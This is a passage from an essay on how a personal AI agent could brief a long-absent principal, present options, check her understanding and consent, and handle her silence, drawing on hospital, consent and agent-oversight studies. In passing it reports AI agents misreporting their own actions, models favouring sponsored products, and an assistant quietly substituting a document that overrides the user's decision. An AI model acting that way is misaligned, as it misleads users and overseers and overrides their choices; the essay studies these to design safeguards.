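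The agent should therefore press her to engage with the decision without steering her towards any option, and it should press equally hard whichever option it expects her to pick. It should use real dates and say why it is contacting her now. She should be able to postpone the decision to a date that still leaves enough time. If she says she doesn't want to deal with it at all, the agent should record that as a refusal, not as silence, ask once whether she wants someone else to decide, and then stop chasing her.

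An agent may also press too little. If it will buy the annuity it recommends unless she objects, its recommendation goes through when she stays silent, so it has no reason to ring her on 1 February. Agreeing the sequence of messages with her before any decision is pending would guard against pressing too much or too little, because she could then see whether the agent had chased her more or less than she asked.

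## Briefing the principal and presenting the choice

Suppose the woman keeps the appointment on 1 February. The agent has half an hour to explain a decision that its own past choices have partly shaped. She last read a fund statement nine years ago and will rarely know enough to notice if the agent leaves something out.

### What the briefing should contain

The table sets out a possible briefing for the 80-year-old man whose agent turned down a sheltered flat, had his house adapted and extended his home-care contract. The new details are fictional.

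| Part of the briefing | What the agent might tell him |
|---|---|
| The decision and its deadline | You need to decide whether to stay at home or move. A sheltered flat across town is available until 31 May. |
| What has changed since he last engaged | Your savings have fallen to $9,000, and home care costs 9% more. |
| What the agent decided and assumed | I turned down a flat last March, spent $14,000 on a stairlift and bathroom, and extended your care contract by two years. I assumed you wanted to stay at home, but I never asked. |
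| Options already closed | The flat near your house has gone. You can no longer pay a deposit without borrowing. |
| Live options | You can stay with your present care, pay for more care, borrow to take the flat, or wait for one nearby. |
| What is uncertain | I could not find out how long the local waiting list is. Nobody can tell how long you will manage the stairs. |
| Who gains from the outcome | The company that runs me receives $300 a year while you keep the care contract, and nothing if you move. |

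The briefing states the decision first because the principal needs it to judge which of the later facts matter. It then covers what has changed since he last engaged, which should mean the last time he thought a decision through, even if he has pressed "approve" every week since. Otherwise the briefing might cover only the past week for someone who stopped paying attention five years ago.

The agent's history is the hardest part of the briefing to select. The briefing could include the actions that removed an option or made one more expensive, and the assumptions that would change the agent's advice if they were wrong. All three of its decisions about the man's home assumed that he wanted to stay there. The briefing should mention closed options separately, because a list of the options still open can look complete. Once the man knows about the care contract, he can also ask whether the company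 would waive its penalty for leaving.

When describing uncertainty, the agent should separate what it failed to find from what nobody can know, because someone may still be able to find out the former, for example by ringing the landlord about the waiting list. When disclosing interests, it should state the sum and which choice earns it, since "we may receive payments from partners" gives the principal nothing to act on. The disclosure should come at the end of the briefing and the recommendation after the briefing, so that the principal hears the recommendation with the disclosure fresh in mind.

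The briefing should fit on about a page, with the details available to anyone who wants them. Nobody has tested such a briefing on people returning after years of delegation, but hospitals have tested a fixed briefing structure for people returning from much shorter absences.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Doctors finishing a shift have to brief the incoming doctors on patients the incoming doctors may never have met. I-PASS gives this conversation a set order. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then summarises what they have heard.

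Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine North American hospitals. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), they compared 5,516 admissions over six months before the change with 5,224 over the same calendar months after it.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
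| Harm from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. But unpreventable harm stayed much the same, as we would expect if better communication caused the improvement. The doctors who classified each incident also did not know which period it came from.

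The effect of the set order is harder to judge because the hospitals also ran workshops and role-play sessions, and senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed.

A follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), covered 32 hospitals. The share of written handovers with all five parts rose from 10% to 74%, and harmful events linked to handovers fell by 47%. The doctors reported the harmful events themselves, and they knew about the new programme and may have hoped it would work.

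Staff can also like a new handover process that does little to measurably improve patient outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 70% of the staff surveyed thought communication and safety had improved. Readmissions, infections and other complications did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the programme and the 972 admitted after it. The study could have missed a real benefit, because those outcomes depend on much besides handovers, but staff approval is not enough to establish one.

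A version for families is closer to the woman's case because it includes people without medical training. Parents joined the daily ward rounds and received written summaries, and *Patient and Family-Centered I-PASS SCORE Program* trained staff to use plain language. PCORI, an American funder of medical research, reports that harmful errors fell by 38% in a trial with more than 3,000 children at seven hospitals, although the total number of errors did not change. But these parents followed their child's care from day to day, while the woman has been away from her finances for years.

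I-PASS mainly stops busy hospital staff from forgetting to mention things. An AI agent is more likely to judge wrongly that a fund's exit charge doesn't matter than to forget it. The hospital results still support giving the agent a fixed list of topics to cover, including what could go wrong, because a list stops it from dropping a topic it considers unimportant. But they give little idea of how well an untrained person would choose after the briefing.

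### Checking an agent's account of its work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work. Most of the researchers were from Microsoft, and each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed.

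The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between summaries, so the list may have had easier ones. Still, participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. An account of how carefully the agent gathered quotes could reassure the woman in the same way, even if the agent had used the wrong age for her.

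For the final study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's work and compared this display with the ordinary record.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the agent's answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

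The new display made people faster without meaningfully improving their accuracy, and it made them more confident in their mistakes. With 12 participants, even the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could also redo the task in the browser, which may have evened out the accuracy of the two displays. A principal is unlikely to redo twelve years of financial decisions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside completed requirements added to the false confidence. They had marked up the displays by hand based on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly reported as met also got ticks. An agent briefing the woman should therefore list its assumptions prominently but not mark its own work as correct.

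People also need to see what an agent decided against. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Atlas, a display for researchers returning to a long piece of work by an AI agent. It shows the agent's decisions as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and gives reasons for those it ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items.

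The chat log contained the same rejected directions, but participants struggled to find them there. They rated how well they could follow the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas. Eight saw the rejected directions as options they might still pursue. This gives some support for telling a principal about closed options, since a few may be recoverable.

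Suh and colleagues measured only how well participants felt they understood, and people in the Microsoft-led study had felt surer while being wrong. More encouragingly, during a later week of free use, one participant who had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded learned from the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended data. But the average run contained 28 postponed or rejected options, so a full tree of twelve years' decisions would be unreadable.

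In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) propose organising such displays around the user's mandate, meaning the user's expectations of how the agent will do the task. The display would group actions under the user's goals instead of listing them by date. For the woman, one heading might be "keep enough money within reach", and the transfer to the fund with the exit charge would appear there as a possible breach, whereas in a list sorted by date it would look like any other transfer.

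They argue for this design but have not tested it. Any mistake in the mandate would also carry over into the design, so an agent with an outdated idea of the woman's goals would sort its actions under the wrong headings.

Mittal and colleagues' evidence on misreporting is a reason not to rely on the agent's word. They found 4,367 Reddit posts describing failures by AI agents, mostly in programming communities. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent misreported its own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file it had not touched. People post about unusual or annoying experiences, so this does not show how often agents misreport. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the users generally thought the more serious kinds were harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such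 as screenshots or a replay.

### Should the agent recommend an option?

After the briefing, the woman will probably ask, "What would you do?" If the agent refused to answer, it would be withholding some of the help she employs it for. It knows the market better than she does, and she could make an expensive mistake if she had to choose among the four options without its advice.

But hearing the answer may change what she thinks. Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. Suppose she has $400,000 and, on her own, would have put $100,000 into an annuity. If the agent first suggests $300,000, she might think that too much and settle on $250,000. She would feel she had made up her own mind, but most of the change would have come from the agent's figure.

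One remedy is to have people commit to a view before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with other "cognitive forcing" methods, designed to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. The others made people wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. The methods reduced reliance on wrong recommendations significantly more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. The main result combines the methods, so it is weaker evidence for committing first in particular.

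Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The methods also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Many people hand over their finances to avoid thinking about them, so after long delegation they may be the most likely to resent these methods and the least likely to benefit.

If the agent asks the woman for a first view before she understands annuities, she will guess, and she may then defend her guess. The agent would do better to brief her first and then ask about her priorities, such as whether she would be more upset to run short of money at 90 or to leave her children less. She could then make a provisional choice, hear the recommendation and reconsider. The agent should expect her priorities to shift as she learns more, since participants in the Microsoft-led studies often changed what they wanted once they saw what their agent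 had found.

The agent can also make its advice conditional: "If a secure income matters most to you, I'd put about half your savings into the annuity. If leaving money to your children matters more, I'd keep it invested." The principal can then accept the agent's calculations without adopting its guess about her values. If she insists on a single answer, the agent should give one and say which priority it assumed.

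If the principal refuses to state a view before hearing the agent's recommendation, the agent should not withhold its advice to punish her. It can give the recommendation and record that she heard it before choosing. Anyone who later reviews the decision would then know not to treat her agreement as an independent opinion.

### What patient decision aids achieve

Medicine has a well-tested alternative to a bare recommendation, the patient decision aid. This is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options, with the likely benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a 2024 review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues for the Cochrane research network, combined 209 trials involving more than 107,000 participants.

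| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options, on a 100-point scale | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Patient takes a passive role in the decision | 0.72 times as likely |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |

These are large effects for printed or online information. If, for example, 30 in 100 patients would otherwise have made an informed choice in line with their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to about 53. Nearly half would still not make such a choice.

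The aids were for patients facing a medical decision, few of whom would have left their health to someone else for a decade, and usual care sometimes involved little information. Even so, this evidence is stronger than any available on displays of agents' work because it comes from many randomised trials. It supports setting out the woman's options side by side and helping her weigh them. A decision aid also has an advantage over a personal agent because it is written for everyone facing the decision and so cannot be tailored to one person's weaknesses.

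### Order, defaults and framing

The layout of a comparison can favour one option even when the facts are accurate. The woman may judge the other options by how much less secure they are if the annuity comes first, but judge the annuity by the freedom she would give up if staying invested comes first. The agent could choose the order at random so that it can't favour the option it prefers, although whichever came first could still influence her. A table that gives the same facts about every option would reduce that influence.

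Defaults have a stronger effect, as shown by the Swedish savers, nearly all of whom stayed in a fund that had become much riskier. The agent could offer her equally prominent buttons for the annuity, staying invested, a mixture and deciding later. It should not fill in the annuity application and show her only an "approve" button. It should also explain that it chose its fallback because that option is easy to reverse, or she may take it for a recommendation.

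The way annuities are described strongly affects whether people choose them. In *Why Don't People Insure Late-Life Consumption?* (2008), Brown, Kling and colleagues asked older Americans to choose between financial products for fictional people. When the description focused on how much each person could spend, 72% preferred a lifetime annuity to a savings account, compared with only 21% when it focused on investment and account values. The choices were hypothetical, but the gap is large enough to matter even if real buyers were much harder to sway.

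Suppose the woman could buy an annuity for $100,000. The agent could truthfully tell her that she would receive $6,000 a year for as long as she lived, or that if she died after five years, she would have paid $100,000 and received $30,000. The first description makes the annuity sound like protection and the second like a bad bet, so the agent should give her both. It should do the same for staying invested.

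### How an agent can steer someone unintentionally

An agent that has known someone for twelve years can influence their choice just by trying to be relevant. Suppose ten considerations bear on the woman's decision, five on each side, and the page has room for four. The agent picks the four it expects her to care about most. Because she once said she disliked risk, three of them favour the annuity. Every statement is true and the agent only meant to save her time, but she sees a lopsided case.

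Her answer may then reinforce the mistake. If the briefing is mostly about stock-market crashes, she may say they worry her. The agent records this as further evidence that she dislikes risk, and its next briefing emphasizes crashes even more.

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, suggests that people may welcome this kind of influence. The researchers used automated methods to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It was more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these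 harms.

The researchers could see the conversations but usually not what happened afterwards, so they mostly measured the risk of harm, not harm itself. Claude was also mostly answering people who had come with a question, whereas a personal agent acts between conversations and chooses when to raise a subject. A personal agent's user may also have far more conversations with it. Three a day for twelve years is about 13,000 conversations, and at a rate of one in a thousand, 13 would carry a severe risk. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the risk probably varies between people and topics.

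The briefing should include some personal information, because the woman needs figures for her own age, health and tax position, and has no use for a paragraph on mortgages if she doesn't have one. But the agent could write a second version using only her accounts and circumstances, without its notes on her personality and preferences, and compare the two. If the version written with the notes leaves out a consideration that the other includes, the agent should restore it or tell her why it is missing. If the recommendations differ, the agent should show her the note responsible: "I'm suggesting the annuity partly because you told me in 2027 that you hated risk. Is that still true?" But the same model would write both versions, so the comparison would not reveal any slant they shared.

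### Three safeguards

The agent should make the best case for the option it does not recommend. A list of drawbacks followed by "but some people prefer it" would not be enough. If the agent favours the annuity, it might describe someone who would be right to stay invested, such as a woman with another secure income and a son who will need support, and then ask the principal how closely that description fits. Showing both cases to a stranger would be one way to check this. If the stranger can easily tell which option the agent prefers, the agent should rewrite the weaker case.

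She should also be able to inspect the source records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a user who suspects an agent acted wrongly needs to reconstruct who authorised what, on what basis, and which content influenced the decision. Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar view in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They want developers to make it easier to connect an agent's final output to the work behind it, and they want organisations that use agents to guarantee independent review and access to records after a failure.

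In the woman's briefing, a claim about an exit charge should therefore link to the fund's document, and a claim about her past wishes should link to what she wrote at the time. A link to the agent's summary of either would repeat any mistake the agent had made. But some participants in the Microsoft-led studies trusted a wrong answer merely because it came with evidence, and some did not open all of the evidence, so twenty links could reassure her even if she learned nothing from them. It may help more to sit with her while she checks the two or three facts on which the choice depends.

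A second adviser can check records she would never open. For a decision about most of her savings, she could pay a human adviser a fixed fee that does not depend on what she buys, which avoids the incentive that did so much damage at British Steel. An AI system from another company would be cheaper, but it might share some of the first agent's errors if both were trained on similar material. Either adviser should work from the original documents, since relying on the agent's summary would mean missing whatever it left out. The adviser should also form a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, because advisers are open to anchoring too.

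If the advisers disagree, the woman may be no better at choosing between them than she was at choosing between annuities. But she can ask them which fact or assumption they disagree about. If they expect different rates of inflation, she can ask how each option would fare under both forecasts. If one assumes that she wants to leave her children $200,000 and the other that she would be content to leave nothing, she can tell them what she wants.

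## Checking that consent is meaningful

Suppose the woman has been through the briefing, heard both advisers and decided to put $300,000 of her $400,000 into an annuity that pays $18,000 a year for life. She tells the agent to go ahead. She might say the same thing if she had misunderstood the contract or felt too awkward to refuse, so the agent can't tell from her answer alone whether to start the paperwork.

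### What consent requires

The usual conditions for informed consent come from the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. The person must be competent to decide, receive the relevant information, understand it, choose voluntarily and authorise the act. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) uses a very similar list for medical research, and its definition of understanding includes seeing how the information bears on one's own situation. The woman may know, for instance, that annuity payments stop at death without connecting this with her hope of leaving money to her children.

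Faden and Beauchamp also distinguished real authorisation from consent that only satisfies an institution's rules. A customer's click can count as valid consent even if the customer misunderstood the contract. And someone who understands everything and says "that sounds sensible" may still not have decided.

### Out of practice or unable to decide?

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their choice in order to make a decision. Those who cannot do any one of these things lack capacity in law only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The test concerns one decision at one time, so a man might have the capacity to choose a home insurer but not to sell his house. The Act covers property and financial affairs as well as health,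 according to Cardiff University's guide, *mental capacity*.

The opening principles of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presume that everyone has capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and an unwise choice does not by itself show incapacity. The Act's official notes give two examples of help: finding a setting where the person is comfortable, and involving an expert who can help them express their views.

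Most principals who return after long delegation will be out of practice rather than incapable of deciding. If the woman can't tell which of two quotes pays more over twenty years, it's probably because she hasn't compared such things for nine years. She may manage it after half an hour's explanation, so the agent should help her before assessing her understanding, and let her use notes. Under the Act, people who can retain information only for a short time may still have capacity. An agent that mistook lack of practice for incapacity would take decisions away from people because they had delegated a lot.

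One conversation may not be enough to tell lack of practice from illness. If she is only out of practice, she should struggle mainly with the subjects she handed over and improve with teaching, whereas an illness might also make her lose track of familiar matters. An agent that talks to her every week could notice such a change. Grief, poor hearing or a new medicine could also explain it, so the agent should suggest a medical assessment and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

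When a patient's capacity is in doubt, clinicians can use a structured interview such as the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. Its set questions test how well patients understand the choice, apply it to themselves, reason about it and state a preference. Trained raters tend to agree on the scores, but there is no pass mark, so the clinician still has to judge whether the patient has capacity. The interview was designed for decisions about medical treatment, so its record is not evidence that an agent's questions about annuities would work.

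### Why confidence and clicks are weak evidence

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, the code passed the check but contained a silent fault, such as a billing program that ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

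Unsurprisingly, participants readily identified the visible faults, which a comment described. They fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it.

Carelessness explains few of these failures, because participants nearly always did more than the required check.

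| What participants did about a silent fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Entering a charge and then an equal refund would have exposed the billing fault, since the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed it. Similarly, the woman could reread the agent's summary repeatedly without noticing that the contract pays her children nothing, but asking her what they would receive if she died in the third year would make her face this.

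People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing silent faults than those who delegated less, so twelve years of using an agent is little evidence that the woman can judge its work. Better programmers did fix more faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the task had mattered.

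A signature is not much better evidence of understanding than a click. Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials, or whose children had. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, 67% understood the risks and side effects, and 52% understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. Only 55% could name at least one risk. These proportions had not risen in thirty years. Some studies questioned people months or years after they had signed, so forgetting probably explains some of the poor understanding.

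Many people who ask for consent don't check what the other person has understood. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, most of them by asking whether participants had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations found no such confirmation in nearly 83%. The two studies involved different staff, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone was exaggerating. Asking for questions is a poor check anyway, because people who have missed something important may not know what to ask.

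### A procedure for checking

In teach-back, a person explains the choice in their own words, and the listener corrects any misunderstanding and checks again. The systematic review *Teach-back* includes this second check in the method. The agent could begin with teach-back and then ask three questions that are harder to answer by repeating the briefing.

| Step | What the agent might ask or do | An answer that should worry it |
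|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | "How would you explain this purchase to your daughter?" | "It's a savings account that pays 6%." |
| Worst outcome | "What's the worst that could happen if you buy it?" | "Nothing. It's guaranteed." |
| Alternative | "What happens to the money if you don't buy it?" | "Was there another choice?" |
| Changed facts | "What would make you choose differently?" | "Nothing, as long as you recommend it." |
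| Pause | Leaves her with the one-page briefing for a week | |
| Confirmation | "Do you still want to buy it? You can say no or take more time." | "I suppose so, if it's too late to stop." |

She doesn't need to know how insurers set their prices. When describing the worst outcome, she would only need to say that if she died after three years, she would have received $54,000 for her $300,000 and her children would get none of the rest. She might instead say that with 3% inflation, her $18,000 a year would buy only what about $10,000 buys now by the time she was 87. The question about the alternative should also cover what happens if she makes no choice, which the Mental Capacity Act counts as relevant information.

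The changed-facts question is the hardest to answer by rote. Suppose the woman says she would keep the money invested if she became seriously ill. If she has a hospital scan next month, the agent should suggest waiting for the result. An answer of "nothing" can also be acceptable. Someone who dreads managing investments might want the annuity in almost any circumstances, but she should be able to give that dread as her reason.

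Researchers have mostly tested teach-back as a way of teaching, with mixed results. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covers nine randomised trials. In one, 30% of carers who had a programme that included teach-back made an error when giving a child medicine at home, compared with 54% of those who had standard counselling. But the programme also included picture-based instructions and a demonstration. In another trial, adding only teach-back to a visual guide to measuring toothpaste made no significant difference. The review also describes a meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues (2026), which found no consistent gain in knowledge among adult patients and their care partners.

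*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports that knowledge was one of the outcomes that improved most consistently. In one study of heart failure, patients taught with this method still knew more than the comparison group after 90 days.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomised trials. Only one of the three that used questions with feedback significantly improved understanding. Elderly volunteers who could repeat a quiz up to three times scored 89%, against 69% for the others, though some may simply have learned the answers. Longer discussions improved understanding by about half a standard deviation in the trials that Nishimura and colleagues could combine.

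The agent would also use teach-back as a test, but none of these results shows how well a good explanation predicts that the person will stand by their choice. A bad explanation is more informative, because if the woman calls the annuity a savings account, she has misunderstood it, however confident she feels.

The evidence for pausing is also indirect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they dealt with it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing. They may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd, in which case making everyone wait would achieve less. The waiting time already in the woman's schedule would still give her time to reconsider.

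### After a wrong answer

The agent should first assume that it explained the matter badly. If the woman thinks the annuity is an account paying 6%, the agent could draw a chart showing how much of each payment is her own money coming back. It should then ask a new question, because she could easily repeat the correction without understanding it. For example, it could ask, "If you needed $50,000 for a new roof in 2042, where would it come from?" She should answer that it could come only from the $100,000 she had kept.

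If she is still confused, the agent could try again another day or ask a human adviser to explain. It should not keep asking until she happens to say the right thing. If she still can't explain the choice after real help, her "yes" is not enough authority for the agent to buy an irreversible product, and it needs a different kind of authority or a fallback. If illness seems to be the cause, a qualified person should assess her capacity.

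Some people will find these checks insulting. A retired actuary, for example, might reasonably refuse to let software quiz them on annuities. The agent should then record that it could not check the actuary's understanding, rather than count the refusal as a wrong answer, and offer a conversation with a human adviser.

### Who should ask the questions

An agent that tests its principal's understanding can miss errors in its own explanation. Suppose it misreads the contract and tells the woman that her children will receive whatever remains of the $300,000. When she repeats this in the teach-back, the agent will mark her answer correct. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study took a similar risk when they asked the coding agent to check its own code. An agent may also give hints or accept vague answers to finish the task.

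The independent adviser could also question her, without seeing the agent's marks. To illustrate how much this would help, using invented figures, suppose 60 of 100 principals understand their choice, and each examiner passes 90% of those who understand and 30% of those who don't.

| | Agent alone | Agent and independent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand and pass | 54 | 49 |
| People who don't understand but pass | 12 | 4 |
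| People who understand but fail | 6 | 11 |

The second check cuts the share of undeserved passes from 18% to about 7%, but it nearly doubles the number of people who understand and still fail. A failed answer should therefore lead to more help, not to a loss of authority. The second check would help less if both examiners tended to make the same mistakes. An hour with the fixed-fee adviser is probably worth paying for when a decision involves most of someone's savings, but it would be excessive for a two-year broadband contract.

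### Can she simply trust the agent?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that completely specific consent is an illusion, because no one can consent to every detail and consequence of an act. She sees consent procedures mainly as a protection against deception and coercion. People should therefore be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent. On this view, a person may authorise an expert without understanding the details, as patients do before an operation.

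That is a good reason not to examine the woman on mortality tables. But O'Neill's safeguards are hard to provide here. The woman can't withdraw from the annuity after the short cancellation period, and twelve years of trust don't show that nobody is deceiving her now. A surgeon she has known for twelve years is still the same person, but her agent may have had its underlying model replaced a dozen times, and the company behind it may have new owners or have started to take commissions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that even an agent that has passed an audit may later behave differently because of updates or new connections to other tools.

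Patients usually can't assess a surgeon's skill, so they rely on other people to license surgeons and punish bad ones. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that people who use AI agents lack comparable protections. In American law, human agents owe the people they represent loyalty, disclosure and care, and they can lose money or their reputation if they fail. An AI agent has no money or reputation to lose, and its behaviour depends on instructions from several companies, which the user may never see. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

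This argument applies to present arrangements, some of which companies could change. If the company accepted liability for bad recommendations and let outsiders audit its commissions, it would matter less that the agent has no assets. The woman could then rely on the auditor and the company's promise much as a patient relies on medical licensing.

Consent by trust therefore still needs a check, though a shorter one. She should know the worst possible outcome and have a current reason to trust the agent with this kind of decision, such as the adviser's opinion that the price is fair. Since she would be widening the agent's mandate, she should also set limits, for instance by letting it spend up to $300,000 on an annuity before 30 September 2039.

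### Freedom to refuse

An agent that knows someone well can also make it harder for them to change course. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 people imagine investing $10,000 in a start-up and write a letter in support of it with an AI assistant. In the story, a leading investor then pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw too, and they told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Its scripted response differed between groups:

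| The assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a letter keeping the investment pending | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that work | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Questioned it by citing their own earlier reason for investing | 47% | 0% | 53% |
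| Wrote a letter keeping the investment pending, without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, people who got this letter felt no more questioned by the assistant about their decision than people who got the right one. Someone's approval of a document is therefore poor evidence that they want its effects.

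The experiment is less clear about the influence of shared history. Citing earlier work did not reduce sending detectably more than a plain challenge did. Many participants were also wavering, since 43% of those who got the right letter eventually said they would rather keep the investment pending. The money was imaginary, and the shared history was a single scripted session.

Yang also tested real models, where history mattered more. In fresh conversations, five models produced all 130 documents requested. When a similar request contradicted the previous ten rounds of conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the document in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Newer models may behave differently, but ten rounds is very little compared with twelve years.

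These results count against the checking procedure too, because even an offer of advice cut the share of people who carried out their decision from 88% to 61%. If the agent quizzed the woman only when she rejected its recommendation, the quiz would become a way to wear her down. The agent should therefore decide what to ask before it knows her choice. If turning down the annuity would let her old guarantee lapse permanently, refusing needs the same check as buying. A plain "no" should be enough if staying invested would keep all her options open.

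The agent should carry out the woman's refusal as readily as her acceptance. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose, outside the document, any important departure from the user's request and get explicit approval for it. The adviser could also ask her in private what she thinks would happen if she said no. She might fear that the agent would stop paying her bills or that her daughter would be upset, and she may be more willing to say so to someone other than the agent.

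### What a signed mandate proves

A digital signature can settle some questions about an AI agent's authority. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes how a European digital identity wallet could hold a certificate stating that an agent may spend up to €100 on a person's behalf. A shop could check the certificate before accepting an order. The person is generally bound only by what the agent does within that authority, although a seller may sometimes rely on authority the agent only appeared to have.

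But a certificate does not show that the person understood the purchase or was free to refuse it. Rida notes that mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate consent under European law, and that a faulty recommendation might cause such a mistake. The certificate also would not show that an instruction the woman signed in 2029, such as "secure a retirement income", was still what she wanted in 2039.

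Along with the signature, the agent should therefore keep the version of the contract she saw, her answers in her own words and a record of who questioned her, so that a later reviewer could judge her understanding directly. The answers may mention her health or her children's finances, so the insurer should not receive them with the certificate. The company behind the agent might also use good answers to defend itself against a complaint, which is another reason for someone independent to ask the questions.

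Withdrawing a mandate can be harder than signing one. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when several agents are working on a task, one may carry on after the user revokes consent because it has not been told. If the woman changes her mind during the week's pause, her agent should cancel the application with the insurer, the adviser and any other agent involved, and tell her when each has confirmed.

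## What to do when the principal cannot or will not decide

On 2 September the woman's agent has to start its fallback, whatever the reason for her silence. She may never have seen its messages, or she may have read them all and not want an annuity. She may be in hospital for a fortnight, or have developed dementia. If the agent treats all four cases as a missed deadline, it could pester someone who has refused, or give up an option that someone in hospital would have wanted a week later.

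### Four cases

The agent can try the same steps in the same order in each case. It delays if that is safe, and otherwise takes the action that would be easiest to undo. It then brings in a human the principal has named. No one should decide on the principal's behalf before then.

| | Delay | Most reversible step | Named human | Deciding for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
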